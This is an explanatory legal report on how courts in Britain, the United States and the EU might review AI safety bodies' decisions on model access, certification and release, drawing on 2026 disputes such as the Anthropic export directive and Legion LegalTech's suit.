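# Judicial review of AI safety bodies' decisions on model access, certification and release

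## AI safety bodies, their decisions and the courts that review them

An AI safety body is a public body that tests artificial intelligence models, or makes decisions about them, on safety grounds. The term covers the AI safety and security institutes that governments have founded since 2023 and the European Union's AI Office. These bodies work mainly on the most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier models. A few companies develop these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI.

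Most AI safety bodies have no legal powers. They test models with the developer's permission and give advice. Some public authorities, however, can restrict a model, order its withdrawal or demand access to it. A developer that objects can ask a court to examine whether the decision was lawful, a process called judicial review. The court does not decide whether it was the best decision available.

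Courts have reviewed decisions about medicines, chemicals and national security for decades but have hardly begun to review decisions about AI. The closest rulings so far come from lawsuits over the Pentagon's March 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon is not an AI safety body. The law on AI safety institutes therefore has to be worked out largely by analogy with rulings on other public bodies.

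### Three kinds of decision

Disputes about "access" to a model can concern evaluator access, which lets a safety body or auditor test the model, or user access, which lets customers or the public use it. Evaluators often get a model before any customer does. They also often get a version with weaker safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests) so that they can find out what the model can do when it does not refuse.

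Certification is a formal statement by a public or private body that a model, system or developer meets a standard. A release decision allows, delays, restricts, suspends or withdraws a model's availability. A test result is evidence rather than a certification or a release decision, and it gains legal weight when someone with power over the model relies on it.

As of December 2026, developers still make most of these decisions. In Britain and the United States, they choose whether to give government testers access to their models, while in the European Union the European Commission can demand access. No public body in any of the three certifies frontier models as safe, which leaves that work to private auditors. Developers also control release, subject to the Commission's powers and the occasional use of older laws, as when the US government briefly imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic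 models in June 2026.

### The United Kingdom

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies and researchers on a voluntary basis. The department stated that the institute is "not a regulator", that its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it is not responsible for release decisions. The department also cautioned that, for scientific reasons, evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to assure anyone that its safeguards work.

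Two reorganisations have followed, and neither added powers. In February 2025, ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute and turned its attention to crime and national security, as McKeon (2025) reported in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. On 22 July 2026, the government announced that it would distribute the science department's functions among other departments and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute is therefore part of a government department. No Act of Parliament sets it up, and it has no statutory power to compel a developer to hand over a model, answer a question or delay a release.

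The weakness of that position became clear in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on a Financial Times report, says that the company declined to submit the model to the institute although it had given access to similar organisations in the United States. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

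Anthropic had given no reason when ITPro published. Other accounts suggest that the US government was involved. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites a letter in which the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. It also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* makes the stronger claim that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. A request and a prohibition differ in law, and the public accounts do not establish which this was.

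The institute has since regained at least some access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 is among them. He also conceded that a country which relies on other people's technology must be realistic about how permanent such arrangements are. The institute had no legal remedy for the September refusal, since Anthropic breached no duty by withholding the model.

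In the same speech, Narayan promised new measures, chiefly amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, on identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that any reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that suffer an attack (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

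In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a more drastic proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would ban AI systems capable of seriously damaging national security by neutralising or circumventing the human authorities in charge, and would have the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems. An Act of that kind would lead to real release decisions. But this is a private member's bill without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considered it unlikely to go much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November 2026. As of December, no statute appears to have given the institute compulsory powers.

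### The United States

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

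OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, so five leading American developers now take part. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the centre lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, and Congress had passed none of the bills that would have granted it.

At that time the administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review of models before release. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 took the voluntary route instead. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it cannot by itself give them powers over private companies that neither the Constitution nor Congress has provided. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lays down a procedure for frontier models:

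1. Within 60 days, a group of agencies develops a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
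4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will have early access.

The fourth step is evaluator access. The fifth is closer to a release decision because it concerns who may use a model first, but the scheme is voluntary and the order sets no penalty for staying out. The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before any public launch.

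Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite that section as its authority for a licence, but the disclaimer does not stop Congress from creating a licensing scheme or cancel powers that agencies already hold under other statutes. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer that thought the NSA had exceeded the 30 days could not sue under the order alone, but it would keep its existing rights under the Constitution and Acts of Congress.

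Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the designation rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is more critical. It objects that the same director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, that nobody outside can catch an error, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It recommends that federally funded research centres serve as independent assessors, with the government still making the final decision, and that NIST publish criteria for the partners. Separating the director's two roles would add time, though the proposed research centres already hold defence contracts and run secure facilities.

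Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported on 4 August that officials had finished the voluntary framework at about the deadline. They had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

On 29 September the president and six technology companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary undertaking to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. On 4 October the president created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and gave it 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the force's head, Jay Clayton, wants the government to be "the cop on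 the beat" and that the force is considering requiring developers to report incidents.

In the most recent step, officials met the signatories on 3 December. According to the White House, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. These company commitments give CAISI and the NSA no power to refuse a release.

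### Germany and the European Union

Germany decided in June 2026 to found its own institute. The AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the obligations of companies that provide general-purpose models (Article 88). A German institute could test such a model by agreement and pass its findings to the Commission, but it could not use the Commission's powers to restrict the model.

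The Commission acts through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate a model using criteria in an annex to the Act. Those criteria are public, while the threshold for an American "covered frontier model" is classified.

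Four articles hold the binding powers.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission may do | Kind of decision | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and further information from the provider | Information only, without access to the model | The information serves to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code | Evaluator access | Information under Article 91 is insufficient, or the purpose is to investigate systemic risks |
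| 93 | Request measures to comply or to reduce a risk; request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Release decision | The measure is necessary and appropriate; a request to reduce systemic risk needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalty | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond to preliminary findings |

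Articles 91 to 93 use the word "request", but a provider that refuses access under Article 92 or ignores a measure under Article 93 risks a fine under Article 101. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before taking further action. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and close the matter.

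The table does not cover certification. Under the Act, outside bodies certify certain high-risk AI systems, but a provider can put a general-purpose model on the market without a certificate or prior approval. The provider must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, and the Commission can then investigate or intervene. These powers are still much greater than those of any British or American AI safety body.

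The duties on providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026, no compulsory evaluation, restriction or fine under these articles appears to have become public. This is little evidence of whether the Commission has used Article 91, because it can ask a company for documents without announcing it.

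### Review and appeal

A developer that loses before a public body may be able to appeal on the merits or seek judicial review. In a merits appeal, the court or tribunal decides the question again. It may hear fresh evidence, prefer one expert to another and substitute its own decision. In judicial review, the court considers whether the body acted lawfully. If it finds a serious legal error, it normally sets the decision aside and sends the matter back, and the body may lawfully reach the same result again. In the House of Lords case *Chief Constable of the North Wales Police v Evans* (1982), Lord Brightman described judicial review as a review of the manner in which a decision was made. This is a useful starting point but slightly too narrow, because courts also strike down decisions that no reasonable body could have reached.

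The legislature chooses which route of challenge is available. In British telecommunications, for example, companies could once appeal on the merits against many decisions of Ofcom, the communications regulator. In the Digital Economy Act 2017, Parliament kept the appeal to a specialist tribunal but required the tribunal to apply the principles of judicial review. Companies could still take their case to expert judges, but those judges could no longer overturn a decision simply because they thought a different one would have been better.

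The AI Act provides for two kinds of judicial review. When the Commission restricts a model under Article 93, the EU courts can review the legality of the measure. When it imposes a fine under Article 101, the courts have unlimited jurisdiction, which means they may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. So if a provider challenges both a withdrawal and a fine, the judges could recalculate the fine while leaving the assessment of the model's risks largely to the Commission.

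Ordinary judicial review takes place in the Administrative Court in England, in the federal courts in the United States and, for most actions by companies against the Commission, in the General Court of the EU. The grounds on which these courts can find a decision unlawful overlap a great deal, although the labels differ:

- **England:** illegality, irrationality and procedural unfairness, with proportionality as a further test, chiefly where human rights are at stake.
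- **United States:** under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on federal agencies, action that is "arbitrary and capricious", beyond the agency's legal authority, unconstitutional or in breach of required procedure.
- **European Union:** lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the Treaties or of any rule of law on their application (which includes proportionality), and misuse of powers.

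### An invented case

Because there are few real disputes about AI safety bodies, this report uses one invented case to test each principle. In this case, a statute creates an institute and forbids developers to release an advanced model without the institute's certificate. The institute first tests whether the model can carry out a simulated network attack, which means breaking into a copy of an organisation's computer network and reaching a target inside it. The institute's limit is success in half of the runs. The model succeeds in six of ten runs, so the institute refuses the certificate, and the developer challenges the refusal in court.

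The case assumes that a frontier model needs a public certificate before release, which none of the three legal systems currently requires. The test result is deliberately set just over the limit, so that one fewer success would have put the model exactly at it. The case leaves several facts open, including how the institute arrived at a limit of half, why it chose ten runs, what it told the developer about the test and whether it considered a narrower release to selected customers.

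In an appeal on the merits, the developer could ask the tribunal to look at further runs, hear its engineers and grant the certificate. On judicial review, the developer would have to show a legal fault. It might argue that the statute does not let the institute refuse on this ground, that the institute applied its limit without considering anything else, that it withheld evidence the developer needed in order to reply, or that ten runs cannot rationally support the conclusion. If the court accepted the last argument, it would probably quash the refusal, but the developer would still have no certificate. The institute would have to decide again, perhaps after a hundred runs, and the model might fail those too.

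## Which decisions can be challenged, and by whom

In the invented case, the refusal of a certificate keeps the developer's model off the market, and a court in any of the three legal systems would almost certainly agree to review that refusal. Today, AI safety bodies mostly publish test results, warn developers and ask for access to models, and these acts are harder to challenge in court. Before considering whether such an act was lawful, a court decides whether it is the kind of act courts review and whether the claimant has enough at stake to sue.

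### When a test report becomes a decision

A test report usually does not change anyone's legal position. A developer whose model performs alarmingly in an evaluation may lose customers, but it has the same rights and duties as before. American and EU courts generally refuse to review such acts, while English courts are more flexible.

In the United States, the APA allows courts to review "final agency action". Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has completed its decision-making and the action determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. In that case, the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another agency that an irrigation project threatened two endangered species of fish, and ranchers who stood to lose water sued. The advice was formally only an opinion, but it gave the other agency legal permission to harm some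 of the fish if it followed the attached conditions. The Court held that this legal effect made the opinion final.

The Supreme Court took a similarly practical view in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016). The Corps had told a peat company that its land in Minnesota contained federally protected waters. The opposite finding would have shielded the company from government enforcement for five years, so the Court treated the loss of that shield as a legal consequence. The company could sue without first digging and risking heavy penalties, or going through an expensive permit application.

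A closer parallel to an AI evaluation is a 1993 report in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. Tobacco companies and growers argued that the report had led cities and employers to restrict smoking. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), a federal appeals court held that courts could not review the report, because it had influenced those restrictions by persuasion and had no direct legal consequences.

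On this reasoning, a published CAISI evaluation is probably not reviewable, even if the developer loses a large contract because of it. It would become reviewable if a statute attached a legal consequence to the result, such as a ban on release above a threshold or protection from penalties below it. The NSA's designation of a "covered frontier model" is probably not reviewable either, since the executive order attaches no duty to it, but the terms of the unpublished framework could change that.

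The EU test is similar. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the EU courts review acts with binding legal effects but not recommendations or opinions. In *IBM v Commission* (Case 60/81, 1981), IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul a statement of objections, the document in which the Commission sets out its provisional case against a firm suspected of breaking competition law. The Court held that a reviewable act must distinctly change the applicant's legal position. The statement of objections was a preparatory step, and IBM could raise any defect in it when challenging the final decision. A provider unhappy with an AI Office evaluation would probably also have to wait until the Commission imposed a measure based on it.

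English law does not generally require a decision to be final before it can be challenged. The court rules define judicial review as covering a decision, action or failure to act in the exercise of a public function, and judges have long been willing to consider challenges to reports and advice. In *Re Pergamon Press* (1971), the Court of Appeal held that government inspectors investigating a company had to act fairly, although they decided nothing, because their report could ruin reputations and lead to legal proceedings. In *R (Durand Academy Trust) v Ofsted* (2018), the same court considered a school's challenge to a critical inspection report and rejected it on the merits.

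The courts have reviewed guidance without legal force, as in *Gillick* (1985), which concerned a government circular on contraceptive advice to children. In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), the Supreme Court largely limited such challenges to guidance that authorises or approves unlawful conduct. Judges can refuse permission to proceed if a claim comes too early or the claimant has another remedy.

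### Four acts of an AI safety body

No court appears to have applied these tests to an AI safety body, so the answers below are predictions. The last row assumes that the law requires a certificate before release.

| Act | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation | Probably not reviewable | Probably not reviewable | Possibly reviewable if it does serious harm |
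| Private warning to the developer | Probably not reviewable | Probably not reviewable | Possibly reviewable, but likely to be premature |
| Request for access | Not reviewable while the developer may refuse | Probably reviewable under Article 92 of the AI Act | Little to review while the developer may refuse |
| Refusal to certify | Reviewable | Reviewable | Reviewable |

American courts have dealt with private warnings in other industries. In *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had warned ear candle manufacturers by letter that it considered their products illegal and might take action. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the letters were not final because the agency had not finished deciding and the manufacturers could ignore the letters without incurring any new penalty.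 A safety body that privately tells a developer to delay a model would be in a similar position if it had no power to enforce the advice.

Whether a developer can challenge a request for access depends on what happens if it refuses. A request from the British institute creates no obligation that a court could cancel, whereas refusing a request under Article 92 of the AI Act can lead to a fine. The nearest precedent is *Orkem v Commission* (1989), in which the Court of Justice reviewed a binding demand for information in a competition investigation and annulled part of it because some questions would have forced the company to admit wrongdoing. Because refusal under Article 92 can lead to a fine, the Commission would have a weak argument if it claimed that a "request" for access merely prepares a later decision and so cannot be challenged.

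Refusal to certify is the easiest case only on the assumption that the law requires a certificate. If certification were optional, a refusal might hurt sales without changing the developer's rights, and an American court could decline to review it, as one did with the EPA's report on smoking. It is also unclear whether public law applies to private certifiers at all.

### Pressure behind voluntary testing

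Courts usually cannot review a request that has no legal force, which gives officials a reason to prefer requests to orders. In the United States, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech limits this practice. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor withdrew the books. The publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

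The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it and had offered one of them leniency over unrelated breaches in return. The justices held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. In such cases, courts look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences. But in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

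A Commerce Department request for early access to a model could look coercive on some of these factors, because the department had used export controls against Anthropic in June. But both precedents protect speech, so a developer would have to show that officials used pressure to suppress or punish expression, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as expression. A stronger case would involve retaliation for a company's public criticism. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal judge found such retaliation in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

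English courts have no equivalent to First Amendment doctrine, but they have stopped officials from using an existing power as a threat. In *Congreve v Home Office* (1976), the Court of Appeal held that the government could not threaten to revoke valid television licences to extract an extra payment. That reasoning would help a developer only if the official making the threat held some power over it.

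Evidence of pressure is also hard to obtain. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, filed its *Complaint* (2026) under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The *Complaint* alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners vetted by the government. The group pleads this "on information and belief", meaning it has not seen the agreement. In August it had asked four agencies for the text of the testing framework, the names of participants and the legal authority for the scheme. It argues that courts must be able to identify an action before they can review it.

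Allen (2026), writing for a non-profit, argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products. The non-profit had not seen the framework at the time, so this claim remains an inference from the June directive and press reports. The parties reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If the terms of participation include consequences for refusal, a developer or its customer would have a much stronger argument that the scheme contains reviewable decisions.

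### When a statute excludes review

Congress can also exempt decisions from ordinary judicial review. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic rested on export control powers, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 largely removes from the APA. Section 4821 of title 50, printed in the U.S. Code as *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts functions under the relevant part of the Act from the APA's main rules on agency procedure and its whole chapter on judicial review. The more important of the two exceptions covers civil penalties, which the government can impose only after a formal hearing. A developer could therefore disobey an order and contest the penalty, but it would also risk criminal prosecution.

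The exemption is older than the 2018 Act. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, examined an earlier version and recommended that Congress repeal it, but Congress kept the exemption. The conference thought APA review of the Commerce Department's actions "entirely appropriate" in general, but wanted it structured to limit the burden on foreign policy and national security.

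Courts will still hear two kinds of claim. The first is constitutional. A developer could argue, for example, that the government deprived it of property without due process. Courts will hear such claims unless Congress has clearly excluded them, a rule the Supreme Court applied to an intelligence officer's dismissal in *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The second is a claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. In *FedEx v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit allowed FedEx to bring such a claim despite the export exemption, but FedEx lost because the department had not violated a clear command in the statute.

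The Supreme Court has since made *ultra vires* claims harder to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowning company challenged a licence to store nuclear waste. The Court held that they could not obtain ordinary statutory review because they had not become parties to the licensing proceeding, and that their *ultra vires* claim also failed. Such a claim succeeds only if the agency has acted entirely outside its delegated powers and violated a specific statutory prohibition. Showing that the agency misread its statute, which might be enough under the APA, does not meet this test. The claim is also unavailable if the claimant has, or had, another adequate way to obtain review.

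### The Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose that makes drafting software for litigators, was the first customer to test the June directive in court. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a sworn statement supporting Protect Democracy's case. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), he says he learned of the directive on 12 June, when his access to Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models, stopped while he was working. Two of his engineers were using the model at the time, and he had four large projects under way himself. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable 5, so its own customers kept their service.

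The directive applied to foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. Legion is an American company, but all its software developers except Rothrock work in Canada, so it would have been affected even if Anthropic had switched the models off only for foreign nationals.

On 23 June, Legion sued the United States in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended the directive while the case continued. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the defendants included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and that Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the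 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (a law on presidential powers in foreign emergencies) and the APA allow. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model hosted in the cloud.

Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It told reporters it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. Its response illustrates why a customer may sue when a developer does not. The developer needs a working relationship with the officials who will handle its next model.

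The government withdrew the directive on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and Legion regained access after 18 days. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had then voluntarily dropped the case. No judge ruled on the directive. Had the case continued, the government would probably have relied on the export exemption, and Legion would have had to show that its claims fit the narrow exceptions or that the exemption did not apply.

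### Who may sue

A claimant needs standing to bring any such claim in an American federal court. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), it must show that it has suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the injury is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and that a court order would probably remedy it. A claimant under the APA must also have interests of the kind the relevant statute protects or regulates.

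A developer that receives an order easily meets the constitutional test, but a customer has more difficulty because the order affects it only through the developer. Legion anticipated this problem in its complaint, which TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) quotes as asserting that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and had complied only under threat of enforcement.

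Precedent supports Legion's standing. *Bennett v. Spear* held that a claimant can have standing when the government injures it through a coercive effect on someone else. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of rules that bound only car manufacturers, because requiring more electric cars would predictably reduce fuel sales. Legion had lost a service it paid for, and withdrawing the directive restored it.

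Voluntary restrictions would be much harder for customers to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing because they could not adequately link particular removals to the officials rather than to the platforms' own policies. A customer that cannot get an OpenAI model because OpenAI agreed to a limited release would have similar trouble linking the restriction to officials, especially if the agreement is secret.

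Rivals may object that a safety body has been too lenient with a competitor. American courts often accept the prospect of increased competition as an injury, though the rival must still show that the statute protects interests like its own. Public-interest groups have more difficulty. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors' organisations challenged the FDA's decision to relax conditions on an abortion drug that their members did not prescribe. The Supreme Court held that neither moral objection nor money spent opposing the policy gave them standing. A group that merely fears a dangerous model would probably lack standing for the same reason. Protect Democracy avoided this problem by suing for records, because a person whose information request is refused by an agency can challenge the refusal without showing any other harm.

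Under EU law, a provider can challenge a decision addressed to it, but anyone else normally has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. Under *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), individual concern requires a feature that distinguishes the claimant from everyone else, much as if the decision had named it. An ordinary customer of a withdrawn model would rarely qualify. In *Greenpeace v Commission* (1998), the Court of Justice applied the test to environmental campaigners and held that they lacked standing. The EU courts have granted standing to competitors in some competition and state aid cases, particularly when the competitors took an active part in the Commission's procedure.

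England is the most open of the three. A claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and courts have accepted both commercial rivals and campaign groups. In 1994 the High Court let the World Development Movement, an anti-poverty group, challenge British aid for a dam in Malaysia. The judges considered the importance of the issue, the group's expertise and the likely absence of any other challenger. A serious AI safety organisation could make much the same argument against a statutory institute.

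### When the order disappears

A dispute must remain live until judgment. If events leave the court with nothing useful to order, the case is moot and an American federal court must dismiss it. Legion had asked for the directive to be removed, and it was removed. The APA does not provide money damages, so a claim under that Act could not have continued as a claim for compensation.

The government cannot always end a case by withdrawing the challenged act. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), an American citizen sued over his place on the No Fly List, and the government removed him while the case was pending. It declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the case was not moot, because the declaration did not show that the government would not repeat the conduct. Courts can also review an act that ended too quickly for them to finish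 reviewing it in time, if the same claimant can reasonably expect to face it again.

Legion could have made a respectable argument on both grounds. The directive lasted less than three weeks, and Rothrock says the government never disclosed its criteria for suspending or restoring access. He has had to consider moving engineers from product work to backup systems in case access is suspended again. In Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.*, he asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company such as OpenAI. Since Legion builds on several companies' models, an order against any of them might affect it. The government would have answered that it had fully withdrawn the directive and that another order was speculative. The voluntary dismissal left this point undecided. It also left open whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence,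 and without process", which Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer called the real issue, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The longer a restriction lasts, the better a claimant's chance of obtaining a ruling. Luokung, a Chinese software company, sued in March 2021 over a US security designation that blocked American investment, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction in May. The company dropped its case in June after a new executive order removed the restriction (Law360, *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al*, 2021). By then, unlike Legion, it had a judicial opinion on the designation.

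European and English judges have somewhat more room to continue hearing a case after the challenged decision has lost its practical effect. In *Abdulrahim v Council and Commission* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a man removed from an EU terrorism sanctions list could still seek annulment of the listing, partly to restore his reputation. English courts may decide a point that no longer matters to the parties if there is a good reason in the public interest, such as a question of law that will affect many similar cases.

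### Inaction and lax approval

Some claimants might argue that an AI safety body should have tested a model, ordered its withdrawal or refused it a certificate. American law makes it hard to challenge a failure to test a model or order its withdrawal. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a use it had not approved, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that a decision not to enforce the law is presumptively unreviewable, because the agency has to weigh its resources, priorities and chances of success, and because an agency that declines to act is not normally using coercive power against anyone. Congress can displace the presumption by specifying in a statute when the agency must act.

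*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits suits over an agency's delay or failure to act. Environmental groups sued a federal agency, claiming it was failing to protect wild land from off-road vehicles. The Court held that a judge can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take, and that a broad duty to preserve the land did not qualify. A statute ordering CAISI to test every model above a certain size within 30 days would meet this standard, but a general instruction to promote AI safety would not. Under the present voluntary system, CAISI has no duty to test any particular model.

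In the EU, Article 265 TFEU allows an action against an institution that unlawfully fails to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act. If it has not defined its position within two months, the claimant has two more months to sue. A clear refusal counts as a position, so the claimant must instead challenge it under Article 263, which has strict rules on standing. An Article 265 claimant must also show that the institution had a duty to act, but Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act provide that the Commission "may" evaluate and restrict models.

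Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, have some basis for a challenge because Article 89 of the AI Act gives them a right to complain. In competition cases, a complainant can require the Commission to consider a complaint carefully and explain any rejection, but cannot force it to investigate. It is not yet settled whether downstream providers will have equivalent rights.

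English courts can review a failure to act, and in *R v Commissioner of Police, ex parte Blackburn* (1968) the Court of Appeal indicated that it would intervene if a police chief abandoned enforcement of a law altogether. In less extreme cases, judges let the authority set its own priorities. The British institute had no statutory duty to test Mythos 5.1, so a claim based only on its failure to test the model would have had little chance of success.

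Lax approval differs from inaction because the body has made a decision. Suppose the model in the invented case had succeeded in four of ten runs and the institute had certified it. *Heckler* would not prevent a challenge, since the certificate would change the developer's rights. The obstacle in America would be standing. A company that the model had already attacked could show an injury, but a campaign group worried about future attacks would struggle to show one under *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. In England the group would have a better chance of getting the case heard, but it would still have to prove that the certificate was unlawful.

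Groups blocked by these rules can sue developers instead. In November 2026 four non-profits sued five AI companies to freeze frontier development (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). They sued in a California state court under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which cites Politico (*Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*). They want the court to bar the companies from building or deploying anything more powerful than their best existing systems.

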